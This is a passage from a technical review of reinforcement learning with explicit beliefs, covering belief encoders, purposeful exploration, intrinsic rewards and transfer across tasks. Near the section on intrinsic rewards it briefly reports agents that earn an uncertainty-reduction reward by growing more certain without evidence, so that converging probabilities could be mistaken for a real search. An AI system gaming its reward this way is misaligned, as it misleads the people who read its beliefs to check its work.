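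Here $t$ is a probe with a direction and a strength. The sum gives more weight to particles that lie farther out in the probe's direction, so 64 probes with different directions and strengths together describe the shape of the belief. The encoders output either $K$ or its gradient, and the probes are fixed or learned. The gradient is the average position of the particles under these weights. At $t = 0$ it is the ordinary mean, and as the probe gets stronger it moves towards the outermost particles in that direction.

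The other three encoders are neural networks that ignore the order of the particles. Deep Sets puts each particle through the same small network and adds up the results. PointNet also uses a shared network, but keeps the largest value of each feature instead of the sum. The Set Transformer compares particles with one another before it combines them. Each produces 64 numbers, and they have almost the same number of trainable parameters.

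Gupta and colleagues trained these networks in three ways. Some learned from reward alone, together with the policy. Others first learned to produce a code from which a decoder could rebuild the particles (reconstruction pretraining), and others a code that predicted something the designers considered important for the task (task-specific pretraining). After pretraining, they either froze the encoder or kept training it slowly on reward. They trained the $K$ and gradient encoders with learned probes in the same ways, but these gained little.

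### Two beliefs with the same mean and covariance

In the three Ant Tag tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to find and touch a moving target. One of them, Hideout Ant Tag, is designed so that any encoder that keeps only the belief's mean and covariance will fail.

The arena has four dens on a diagonal through its centre, two on each side, at distances of 2.4 and 6.75. In each episode, one near den and the far den on the opposite side are active. The target is in the near one with probability 0.74 and in the far one with probability 0.26. Entering either of the other two dens ends the episode in failure.

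If the active near den is on the positive side of the diagonal, the mean of the belief is 0.74 × 2.4 − 0.26 × 6.75, which is zero (before rounding). The variance along the diagonal is 0.74 × 2.4² + 0.26 × 6.75², or 16.2. The mirror image, with the near den on the negative side, has the same mean and variance, so an agent that receives only the mean and variance cannot tell which dens are safe. The third moment differs, at about −70 in the first case and +70 in the second.

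Agents succeeded in 29% of episodes with the mean and covariance, 72% with the higher moments, and between 70% and 75% with every other encoder. The scores from 70% to 75% are close to the 74% probability that the target is in the near den, so the agents with those scores may have learned to search only there.

### Rebuilding a belief and using it

The table shows success rates in percent for the mean and covariance and for the Set Transformer, whose encoder was frozen after pretraining. For Beacon Sweep, it shows the percentage of beacons reached.

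| Task | Mean and covariance | Set Transformer, reward alone | After reconstruction | After task-specific pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 55 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 32 | 43 | 40 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| Odd–Even | 31 | 22 | 62 | 87 |
| Beacon Sweep | 22 | 21 | 87 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 12 | 13 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 13 | 11 | 13 | 91 |

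In Odd–Even, the agent has to name a hidden whole number from 1 to 50. Each observation is a nearby number with the same parity as the hidden one. A single observation therefore rules out every second number, leaving a belief shaped like a comb. The Set Transformer trained on reward alone scored 22%, less than the 26% an agent would get by repeating its last observation. Reconstruction pretraining raised this to 62%. Task-specific pretraining brought all three set networks to 87%, close to the 88% an agent would get by always naming the most probable number.

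The task-specific target in Odd–Even was the belief itself, as a list of 50 probabilities. Both kinds of pretraining therefore aimed at the full belief, but they penalised different errors. Reconstruction pretraining measures how far probability would have to move to turn the rebuilt belief into the original, so shifting some probability from 24 to 25 counts as a tiny error, even though 25 may be impossible. Task-specific pretraining penalises the same mistake heavily because the encoder has to give the probability of each number separately. As in Poupart and Boutilier's argument, a belief can be close to the correct one by a general measure and still be wrong about the difference that decides the action.

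In the beacon tasks, five survivors send radio signals, and the particles show where signals have come from. Reconstruction pretraining was nearly enough for Beacon Sweep, where the agent has to visit all five. In Faint Beacon, the agent can rescue only one and has to pick the survivor whose signals are rarest, which may differ from the next rarest by as few as five particles in a hundred. In Diffuse Beacon, it has to pick the survivor whose signals are most scattered. After reconstruction pretraining, the Set Transformer succeeded 13% of the time on both, below the 20% expected from choosing a beacon at random. Pretraining on the position of the right survivor raised this to about 90%. Deep Sets and PointNet improved less, perhaps because they don't compare particles with one another.

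Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding that reproduces the belief well is not necessarily a good input for control. The beacon results support this most strongly, but the particles there are not a belief in the strict sense. They show the long-run pattern of signals, whereas a true belief about the survivors' positions would become sharper with every signal. The task-specific labels came from the simulator, and whoever chose them had to know in advance what the decision depends on.

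### When a best guess replaces the uncertainty

A badly chosen pretraining objective can make an encoder drop information the agent needs. For Ant Tag and Lantern Ant Tag, the encoders were pretrained to predict the target's position. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the belief. If the target is equally likely to be in either of two opposite corners, the mean is the middle of the arena, where the target isn't. An encoder can therefore do well in this pretraining while keeping only the mean.

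In ordinary Ant Tag this did little harm. In Lantern Ant Tag, the robot can sense the target from only half the distance, so it has to search for most of the episode. Deep Sets trained on reward alone succeeded in 59% of episodes, the best result of any encoder. Deep Sets pretrained on the target's position succeeded in 30% with a frozen encoder and 26% with further training.

Gupta and colleagues attribute such losses to replacing a belief that has to stay uncertain with a point estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the benefits of a good target do. Reconstruction pretraining, which does not reduce the belief to a point, also lowered the score of Deep Sets, to 38% with a frozen encoder. After pretraining on position, PointNet's score hardly changed, and the Set Transformer's fell only when its encoder was frozen. All five runs in each condition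 also started from the same pretrained encoder, so one bad pretraining run could have affected them all.

### Where simple inputs were enough

Some tasks require an agent to keep very little of its belief. In Car–Flag, the agent has to learn which end of a track holds the reward, and only three beliefs can arise. Agents given the belief's mean and covariance succeeded in 80% of episodes on average, as did agents given raw observations, while agents using set networks reached 100%. In Hideout Ant Tag, agents given raw observations did about as well as those using the best encoders, at 73%, but the raw-observation agents also received the positions of the active dens and their initial probabilities.

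The mean and covariance sometimes beat richer encodings. In Lantern Ant Tag they scored 32%, about the same as PointNet and well above the encoders that report $K$. The higher-moment encoding includes the mean and variance of each coordinate and much more, but not the covariance between the two coordinates. It scored 18% in Ant Tag, compared with 55% for the mean and covariance, and only 4% in Lantern Ant Tag. High powers of distance vary enormously, which may make them hard for a policy network to use.

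An agent can also fail when all the necessary information is in its input. In Beacon Sweep, a hand-written rule that always moved towards the nearest signal reached all five beacons in every test episode. A policy trained on the same signals, without an encoder, collected only 24% of the beacons. The signals arrived in a different order at each step, and the policy did not learn to pick out the right one.

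### The agent's code and the reader's

Given these results, the code that helps the agent most may leave out things that a person reading the agent's beliefs would want to know, but a more complete code may be harder for the policy to use.

One response is to let people read the particles while the policy uses a code, but the particles can then show more than the policy receives. In Hideout Ant Tag, a person can see from the particles which dens are safe. An agent that uses only the mean and covariance gets the same numbers whichever dens are safe. If it walks into a hazard, a person reading the particles may wrongly conclude that the agent had the information to avoid it.

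Sometimes one code can serve both purposes. In Odd–Even, a single linear layer turned the code into 50 probabilities during pretraining. The researchers discarded that layer afterwards, but if they had kept it with the frozen encoder, a person could have read the belief from the same code that the policy used. This would help less in Faint Beacon, where the corresponding layers output only the position of one survivor, because a rescue team would also want to know how close the decision was.

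*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) gives another reason to think that a belief can be both complete and useful. Its planner uses a learned code that it can sample hidden states from, so a person could read the belief by counting samples, as with particles. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (2025) describes the underlying approach and scores such codes by the probability they give to the true state, not by the reward an agent earns with them. Even so, policy and value networks did better with these codes than with summaries of particle sets. Without any search, the networks using these codes beat every baseline by a large margin on the two problems with the largest beliefs, including a partially observed version of Pac-Man. That comparison did not include codes trained for a particular decision, the kind that produced the largest gains for Gupta and colleagues.

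## Do explicit beliefs make exploration more purposeful?

An agent explores purposefully if it takes an information-gathering action when the value of the information exceeds the return lost by taking the action. The value of information is the agent's expected return with the information minus its expected return without it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to policies learned from fixed data, which should explore only if the expected gain from reducing their uncertainty exceeds the return lost by taking the action. An explicit belief contains the probabilities needed for this comparison, but the policy still has to make the comparison or learn to act as if it had.

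### Paying for an answer

Kuo and colleagues designed a task called the oracle bandit to see whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information. The agent has six pulls and eleven levers. One of the first ten levers, picked at random, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh is the oracle, which gives a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means lever 3 is the winner. The oracle gives 0.55 on average, less than any other lever.

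An agent that asks the oracle first and then pulls the winning lever five times earns 25.55 on average. An agent that never asks has to try the ten levers in turn. It has found the winner by its $k$th pull with probability $k/10$, so that pull earns $1 + 0.4k$ on average, and six pulls add up to 14.4. (With the 5% discount per step that Kuo and colleagues use, the totals are about 22.0 and 12.4.) Asking lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.85, because an untried lever yields 1.4 on average and the oracle only 0.55, but it raises the expected total from the other five pulls from 13 to 25. With one pull left, asking would still lose 0.85, and the agent would have no chance to use the answer.

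The RL² agent learned to ask the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently, while the agent with predictive modules reached the optimal policy. Asking by itself is therefore poor evidence of purpose. An agent that asked and then ignored the answer would earn only 11.55, less than if it never asked. It would have to act on the answer in about one game in five to make up the difference.

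The predictive agent's code was also closer to the correct belief than the RL² agent's, in both directions of the state machine simulation. Kuo and colleagues think RL² failed because it had not learned an adequate representation. This is plausible, since the hard part of the task is learning that 0.3 refers to lever 3. But the two agents also learned from different feedback. RL² learns what 0.3 means only through its effect on the return. The predictive module predicts the payout of every pull, so it can learn something about what an answer meant from each pull after the question, whether or not the policy has started to use the answer.

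### Searching and guessing

The predictive agent resembles an earlier agent, variBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019. VariBAD also learns its belief by prediction, but it predicts everything that happens during the agent's time in a task, past and future, instead of only the next step. Without its decoder and prediction objective, variBAD would essentially be RL².

Zintgraf and colleagues compared variBAD with two other ways of exploring on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal can be in any cell that isn't near that corner. The agent gets a reward of -0.1 for each step, except on the goal, where it gets 1. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start and the goal stays in place. A Bayes-optimal agent efficiently searches the cells where the goal could still be, and from the second episode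 it does as well as an agent that knew the goal's location all along. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode.

Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, took about six episodes. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts as if it were true. In the grid, it picks a possible goal, takes the shortest route there, and picks again if it finds nothing. Its belief is correct, so it never heads for a cell it has ruled out. But if it has just walked to the top right corner and then draws a cell near the bottom left, it has to cross ground it already knows to be empty. Because it treats each guess as certain, it has no reason to choose a route that would also be useful if the guess were wrong.

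The same flaw would be worse in the oracle bandit. An agent using posterior sampling supposes that one lever is the winner, and the best action under that supposition is to pull it. The agent would therefore never ask the oracle, and would earn 14.4 even with a perfectly correct belief. In the Tiger problem with a single opening, it would never listen and would open a door at random, for an expected reward of −45.

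VariBAD's belief about the grid is also fairly easy to read. The decoder gives each cell a probability of containing the goal, and Zintgraf and colleagues could watch the probability for each visited cell fall to zero until the agent found the goal. So a person can check whether the agent is searching cells that still have a nonzero probability.

On four tasks with simulated robots, only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which works much like posterior sampling, started to do well in the third episode. RL² did worse than variBAD on one task, in which a running robot has to find out whether to go forwards or backwards, and its training was slower and less stable. The explicit belief seems to have helped, but RL², the black-box agent, clearly explored too.

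Later comparisons have been less favourable to explicit beliefs. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) suggests that an ordinary recurrent agent can train stably without variBAD's separation of task inference from control. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023), the agents with the highest returns had no explicit task inference, both on navigation tasks that test exploration and memory and on harder tasks with simulated robots. Each used a recurrent network to generate the weights of its policy, an arrangement called a hypernetwork. They outperformed a version of variBAD that also had a hypernetwork, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. Hoppmann and Scholz noted in February 2026 that nobody had shown or proved that variBAD is close to Bayes-optimal on more complicated families of tasks.

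### Learning to search from other agents' records

An agent can learn to search even when its training data contain hardly any searching. In *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) adapted variBAD to fixed data. In one task, the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, and the data come from ordinary agents that had each learned to go straight to their own goal. The new agent has to infer from these data that the goal varies and that it should therefore search along the semicircle until it finds the reward. It learned to do this in the first episode and to go directly to the goal in the second. On tasks like this one, the adapted variBAD did much better than methods based on posterior sampling, even when those methods could collect their own data.

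However, fixed data can also teach an agent a false belief. Suppose one recorded agent went to a blue spot and found a reward, and another did the same at a yellow spot. These records could equally come from two tasks with one reward each or from a single task with rewards at both spots. Dorfman and colleagues call this MDP ambiguity. When they did not correct for it, their agent reached the semicircle and concluded that the reward was at the first point it had visited, so it had no reason to keep looking.

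The remedy was to take the movements recorded in one task and recompute the rewards for another. The records then include agents that arrive at a point on the semicircle and find no reward. This works only if the tasks differ in their rewards alone and the designers know the reward functions. If the tasks differ in how actions work, the designers have to collect new data by running each agent's policy in the other tasks. More varied data also helped. A simulated four-legged robot had an average return of 172 when the recorded agents had started from many different places, and 99 when they had all started from one. Even with the less varied data, the robot learned some searching behaviour.

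### Separating the belief from the training

None of these comparisons shows what the belief itself contributes, because the agents also differ in what they learn from. To isolate its contribution, researchers would have to give two agents the same training signal but only one of them a belief. Gupta and colleagues kept the particle filter and learning algorithm fixed, but they mainly compared different encodings of a belief. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of the claim about exploration in an earlier paper, *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained some agents on the exact belief.

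Another experiment used the running robot again but made the reward much harder to find. The robot has 200 steps and should run forwards in half of the tasks and backwards in the other half. It receives no reward for running until it is more than 5 units from where it started, and all movement carries a small penalty. The belief about the correct direction stays at 50–50 until the robot passes the boundary on either side, when the first reward reveals the answer. The best policy is to run past the boundary in one direction and turn round if it was the wrong one.

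An agent that received this exact belief as an input scored −3.0. RL² scored −0.7 and variBAD −1.1, so none of the three learned anything useful. Early in training, the robot moves more or less at random and stays near the start, where moving only lowers its score. It never benefits from finding out which way to run, so it can't learn that the information is useful.

Zintgraf and colleagues then added a bonus for unfamiliar situations. One network learns to copy the output of a second, random network, and its errors are large on inputs it has rarely seen. The agent earns these errors as extra reward during training, and the bonus fades out before the end. The input can be just the robot's state or the state together with the belief. (For RL², the memory state stands in for the belief.)

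| What the policy acts on | No bonus | Bonus for new states | Bonus for new states and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact belief | −3.0 | 639 | 824 |
| The memory state of RL² | −0.7 | 463 | 477 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison because the bonus depends only on the robot's state, so both agents get the same kind of reward. There, the agent with the exact belief did considerably better than RL². This is evidence for the claim, but it comes from one task with an unusually simple belief, and RL² also had to learn to infer the direction, while the other agent was given the exact belief.

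The belief helped most when the bonus depended on it too. When the robot discovers it has run the wrong way, its belief changes, and every place on the track counts as new when paired with the new belief. The bonus then leads it back past the start and out the other side. Agents with a bonus only for new states also left the unrewarded zone, but those that had gone the wrong way tended to return to it and stay there.

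A learned belief has to become accurate before it can help in this way. When variBAD received only the bonus for new states and beliefs, it scored 462, about the same as RL². Its beliefs meant little early in training, so it stopped exploring too soon. HyperX, the agent Zintgraf and colleagues built to fix this, also uses a bonus for visiting places where the belief model predicts badly, and it scored 820.

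Another of their tasks shows more clearly what an agent must give up to get information. A treasure is hidden in tall grass on a circle, with a mountain in the middle. The agent can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain to see where the treasure is and then go straight there. Climbing carries a larger penalty per step but gives a higher total return. VariBAD and RL² learned only to walk round the circle, as did an agent whose belief model had trained on the true task descriptions. HyperX learned to climb the mountain in all ten runs. With only the bonus for bad predictions, it did so about 70% of the time, and with only the bonus for new states and beliefs it never did.

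HyperX and the predictive agent in the oracle bandit seem to solve different problems. In the oracle bandit, the RL² agent had already found the information-gathering action but hadn't learned what the answer meant, and training on prediction teaches that. On the mountain and the running track, the agents did not find the right behaviour, and a better belief did not help them find it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure in language models, where rewarding accurate stated beliefs did not teach the agent when to stop looking and answer. A designer can also make the agent plan. *VariBASed* (2026), for example, combines learned beliefs like variBAD's with sequential Monte Carlo planning, which weighs many simulated futures.

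### When uncertainty should discourage exploration

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) shows that whether an agent should explore more where it is more uncertain depends on the source of the uncertainty, though many exploration methods assume it should. In the paper's bandit task, each lever's average payout drifts over time, and single payouts vary around that average. Both the drift and this noise make the agent less certain of the average, but drift makes a new observation more valuable and noise makes it less valuable.

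Suppose an agent's estimates for two levers are equally uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. Individual payouts have a standard deviation of 1 for the first lever and 3 for the second. By Bayes' rule, one more pull would typically move the first estimate by $1/\sqrt{1+1}$, or 0.71, and the second by $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or 0.32. The first lever is the better one to try, because pulling it is more likely to change what the agent does next. Posterior sampling treats the two levers alike, and so does the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus to each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty.

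Piray measures the value of exploring a lever by the fixed salary an agent would accept to give it up for good. The exploration bonus is the amount by which this salary exceeds the lever's expected payout. Piray proves that the bonus never rises when the noise increases and never falls when the drift increases. An agent with cleaner observations can't do worse than one with noisier observations, because it could always add noise to its own and follow the same policy. Choosing the lever with the highest salary is provably optimal only if the levers the agent isn't pulling stay as they are. For the case where all the levers drift, Piray derives an approximate formula that matched or beat the standard methods in simulations.

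An agent that has to infer both the drift (how fast the world changes) and the noise in its observations can confuse them. If it doesn't allow for noise, it mistakes random variation for change and explores most where observations are least informative. A person reading the agent's beliefs also needs to know the drift and the noise, because an estimate and its uncertainty, like the pair of quantities in Xiao's design, don't show on their own which lever is worth trying.

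### Rewards for evidence and rewards for noise

The bonuses in HyperX are examples of intrinsic rewards, which an agent receives for exploring, regardless of how well it does at the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes several kinds. Novelty rewardsLead the agent to situations it has rarely met, and prediction-error rewards lead it to observations it predicted poorly. Empowerment rewards it for reaching situations where its actions strongly influence what happens next. Information gain rewards it for reducing its uncertainty about how the environment works, so the agent must have a belief to compute it.

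The belief matters because an outcome can be surprising without teaching the agent anything. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair. It can't predict the next flip, so each flip carries one bit of surprise, however many it has seen. But the information gain is zero because there is nothing left to learn about the coin. Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain rewards fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment, while noise can keep producing prediction-error rewards indefinitely.

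Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a small environment in which agents must choose between watching noise and gathering evidence. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a randomly coloured digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so there is nothing to learn from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

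Viteri and colleagues consider one way of acting to be better exploration than another if its record could be used to produce a convincing record of the other, but not the reverse. An agent that inspected could produce a convincing record of play by tossing a coin for the colours and copying what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played can't reconstruct the answer inspecting would have given, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent's guess is no better than a coin toss.

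Nevertheless, several intrinsic rewards favour playing:

- A novelty reward based on counts pays more while the display is on, because the agent sees a wider variety of observations. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection.
- Surprise is worth two bits at startup in either mode. After that, the random colours bring another bit each time the display changes, so with any discounting the best policy is always to play.
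- Empowerment is one bit whenever the buttons control the display and zero when it is off.

The result for counts is notable because earlier work had interpreted count-based rewards as a form of information gain, as Caron and colleagues point out. In the alarm environment, the count rewards the agent as if it still had to learn how often each observation occurs, even though the agent already knows the rule behind the display.

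An agent rewarded for information gain earns more by inspecting than by playing if later rewards count for even slightly less. Viteri and colleagues give a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, one quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, one eighth to one that rings at the second, and so on. Inspecting gains the agent one bit immediately. After the alarm's first opportunity to ring, an agent that inspected has gained 1.5 bits on average, and one that played has gained 0.8.

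Not every reward based on a belief is safe, though. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Learning all four is obviously better. The table shows the total reward for each choice under four ways of measuring how much the belief has changed:

| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
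|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in the square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards favour learning less because they measure how far the belief moves at each step, and several short moves can add up to more than a single long one. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because, on average, their totals depend only on where the belief starts and ends.

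Viteri and colleagues prove that these two rewards always give a higher total to the better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the prior gives every world some probability, and the agent does not discount the rewards. The theorem does not cover the alarm environment, which has infinitely many possible worlds. Without discounting, the total there is two bits whether the agent inspects or plays. The theorem also applies only to policies that maximise the reward exactly, and the agents on the running track show that training may not find such a policy.

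Even a perfect information bonus rewards evidence whether or not it is useful. With one pull left in the oracle bandit, asking the oracle would yield 3.3 bits of information and pulling an untried lever about 0.5. An agent that maximised information would ask the oracle, giving up 0.85 of reward for an answer it had no time to use. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need the bonus. It is an aid to training, which is why Zintgraf and colleagues reduced theirs to zero over time.

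The reward is also only as reliable as the belief used to calculate it. *Distill-Belief* (2026) trained agents to locate the source of a physical field, rewarding them for reducing uncertainty. Training worked well when a particle filter calculated the reward, but calculating it from the agent's own learned belief gave worse results and let the agent take shortcuts. An agent rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty can earn reward by becoming more certain without evidence. Its belief would still be readable, but a person watching the probabilities converge on one answer could mistake this for a successful search.

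## Do agents with beliefs transfer better to new tasks?

An agent transfers what it has learned if training on one task helps it with another. An agent that has mastered the Tiger problem could face several kinds of change. Its hearing might become more accurate, which changes a number in its model but not what it has to find out. A third door might be added, so that the agent needs a belief about something that never came up in training. Or an engineer might replace its microphone with a camera and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Results for one kind of change are weak evidence about the others, and most experiments so far have tested the first kind, a change in numbers.

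### More accurate hearing

Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the changing Tiger problem with 70% hearing accuracy, then tested them at 80% without further training. The agents with a predictive module had a return of −15.94 ± 3.82, compared with −25.56 ± 1.80 for the RL² agents. Kuo and colleagues describe the predictive agents' return as near-optimal and suggest that these agents had captured the belief update that the two versions share.

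Some of this gap probably existed before the transfer. RL² had not reached the Bayes-optimal return at 70% either, so it started the new version with a worse policy.

The near-optimal score is also less impressive than it sounds. Episodes in this task lasted 30 to 40 steps, and rewards were discounted by 5% per step. An agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, about the same as the predictive agents. Those agents did not all do this, since their returns would then have been identical. But if −15.94 is near-optimal, an agent can come close to the optimum here without using its belief. Training at 70% accuracy may even encourage agents to keep listening. With a moving tiger and that accuracy, an endless run of sounds from one side raises the correct belief only to 0.92, and opening the other door then has an expected reward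 of just 1.7.

### How demanding is the test?

The Tiger problem with a fixed tiger, a single opening and no discounting shows more clearly what an agent can gain by adjusting to a new accuracy. The best rule is to wait for a lead of four sounds at 70% accuracy and three at 80%. The table gives the expected total reward for each rule:

| Rule | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of three | −4.43 | 3.46 |
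| Open at a lead of four | −2.94 | 2.96 |

An agent that keeps its 70% rule when hearing accuracy rises to 80% earns 2.96 instead of 3.46, a loss of 0.5. It listens 6.6 times on average when 4.8 would do, but it almost never meets the tiger. In the reverse transfer, described earlier, the agent loses about 1.5 because it meets the tiger once in 14 games. Kuo and colleagues tested the first direction, from worse hearing to better. A near-optimal return there does not show that an agent re-estimated the accuracy, since an agent that kept its old rule would do nearly as well.

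Any agent would have found it hard to re-estimate how accurate the sounds were in this task. The agent never learns directly whether a sound was correct, so its main evidence is how often successive sounds agree. With a moving tiger, they agree 56% of the time at 70% accuracy and 64% of the time at 80%. Over a 40-step episode, that is a difference between about 22 and about 25 agreements, which is about as much as the count typically varies by chance.

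An ideal Bayesian agent trained only on episodes with 70% hearing accuracy would not adapt to a different accuracy. The correct prior for its training gives every other accuracy a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. It would keep updating its belief as if its hearing were 70% accurate. At a lead of four in the fixed version, it would report 0.97 when the correct probability is 0.996. This error does little harm because it makes the agent too cautious.

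A more demanding test would use accuracies at which the old rule does badly. At 90%, a lead of two is best, and waiting for four loses 1.2. At 60% the task is much harder, but a lead of four is still best, so a test there would not measure re-estimation.

### Parameters that vary during training

An agent has a reason to infer a parameter if that parameter varied during training. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) points out that the designer usually chooses which tasks an agent trains on, and this choice determines the agent's prior. A new task drawn from the same range differs from the training tasks only in its parameter values, and the prior is right by construction.

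*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Lux AI Season 3, a competition in which two teams of spaceships play five matches in a row on a map they can only partly see. The simulator draws hidden parameters, such as how much a nebula reduces vision and which tiles score points, and keeps them for all five matches. The agent has one memory that it clears after every match and another that it keeps throughout. A decoder uses both memories to estimate the hidden parameters, with an uncertainty, and is trained on their true values. The agent separately tracks the probability that each candidate tile scores points, updating it by Bayes' rule whenever its team's score changes.

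This agent won more often than recurrent agents and agents without memory. But it also had a reward for information gain, a network designed around the map's symmetry, and four specialised policies for different kinds of opponent. So the comparison supports the design as a whole but does not show how much the belief contributed.

### Levers that never won in training

In their other transfer test, Kuo and colleagues changed what the agent had to find out. They trained agents on oracle bandits where the winning lever was always one of the first five, then continued training on bandits where the winning lever was one of levers 6 to 10. The predictive agents learned the new tasks significantly faster than RL².

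The new tasks are well outside the original training range. In the original tasks, the oracle's answers range from 0.1 to 0.5, and levers 6 to 10 never give a reward above 1. In the new tasks, the answers range from 0.6 to 1.0, which the agent has never seen, and they refer to levers it has learned to avoid. A person who understood that the answer is a tenth of the lever's number could apply that rule at once. The agents had to keep training, so the test measures how quickly they learned, not whether their beliefs already covered the new levers.

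Faster learning is still useful, but it may not be due to transfer. Predictive agents already learn the oracle bandit better than RL² during the original training, so they might have been just as far ahead if both kinds of agent had started on levers 6 to 10 from scratch. Measuring transfer would require comparing each agent with an untrained copy to see how much time the earlier training saved. Kuo and colleagues call for a more comprehensive evaluation of how representations affect generalisation beyond the training range.

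Sometimes no belief would help an agent transfer to a new task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned long division and then has to navigate. Its knowledge of division is irrelevant to navigation, whatever algorithm it learned with.

### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar histories

An agent can also face unfamiliar histories in an unchanged task, for example after a mistake takes it somewhere it would normally never go. The correct belief update is still the same, so an agent that has learned the update should cope, but one that has only learned what to do along its usual route may not.

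Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in 2022 with their GRU networks on the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike. They left training unchanged but collected the test histories with policies that replaced the network's chosen action with a random one 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. They then estimated how much information the memory state carried about the correct belief. This information rose during training under every policy, even the fully random one, but was lower when more actions were random.

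Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the rise under noisy policies occurs partly because estimating returns requires a richer summary. The networks also took random actions 20% of the time during training, so they had learned from varied histories. Some of the drop may also come from the measure, because the most information a memory state can carry about the belief depends on how varied the correct beliefs are. A wandering agent has different beliefs from one that walks straight to the goal.

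This is good evidence that the networks had not just memorised their usual routes. It is weaker evidence that they had learned the belief update, because a network that only recorded its history would pass this test too. Lambrechts and colleagues also did not change the environment's transition or observation probabilities, so the result does not show what happens when the old update is wrong.

### Not knowing which environment one is in

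An agent may need a belief in a new environment even if it sees everything there. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which finds them 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training on reward teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, although it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

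The map gives the otters' location, so the task is fully observed. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read maps in general, because several ways of reading them fit the training zoos equally well. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a partially observed problem, which they call the epistemic POMDP. ("Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance.) The agent starts with a prior over possible environments $M$, and the training data $D$ turn it into a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. Each episode begins with a draw from this posterior. The agent sees the state of the environment it is in, but not which environment was drawn. For a policy $\pi$ with return $J_M(\pi)$ in environment $M$, the expected return is

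$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

A policy's return averaged over the prior on environments equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true environment was drawn from that prior. The policy that maximizes this average may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Examples are peeking and, in the Tiger problem, listening.

Ghosh and colleagues use pictures of clothing to demonstrate the problem. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning always gives the same answer to the same picture, so on new pictures it either succeeds at once or repeats the same wrong guess forever.

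Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with 0.3 and a pullover with 0.1. An agent that rules out each wrong guess and then tries the next most likely label makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't rule anything out. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best policy is to guess at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here leads to 1.7 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes in 40% of cases. All three agents would have perfect scores on the training pictures.

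### Ensembles in place of a belief

Nobody can compute the posterior over environments for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with a method called LEEP. They drew four random samples, with replacement, from the training levels and trained one policy on each. The policies agree where the training data determine the best action and may differ elsewhere. A penalty discourages each policy from differing too much from a combined policy. To form the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. If three policies choose left with probability 0.95 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.95, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas an average of the four would go left about 73% of the time.

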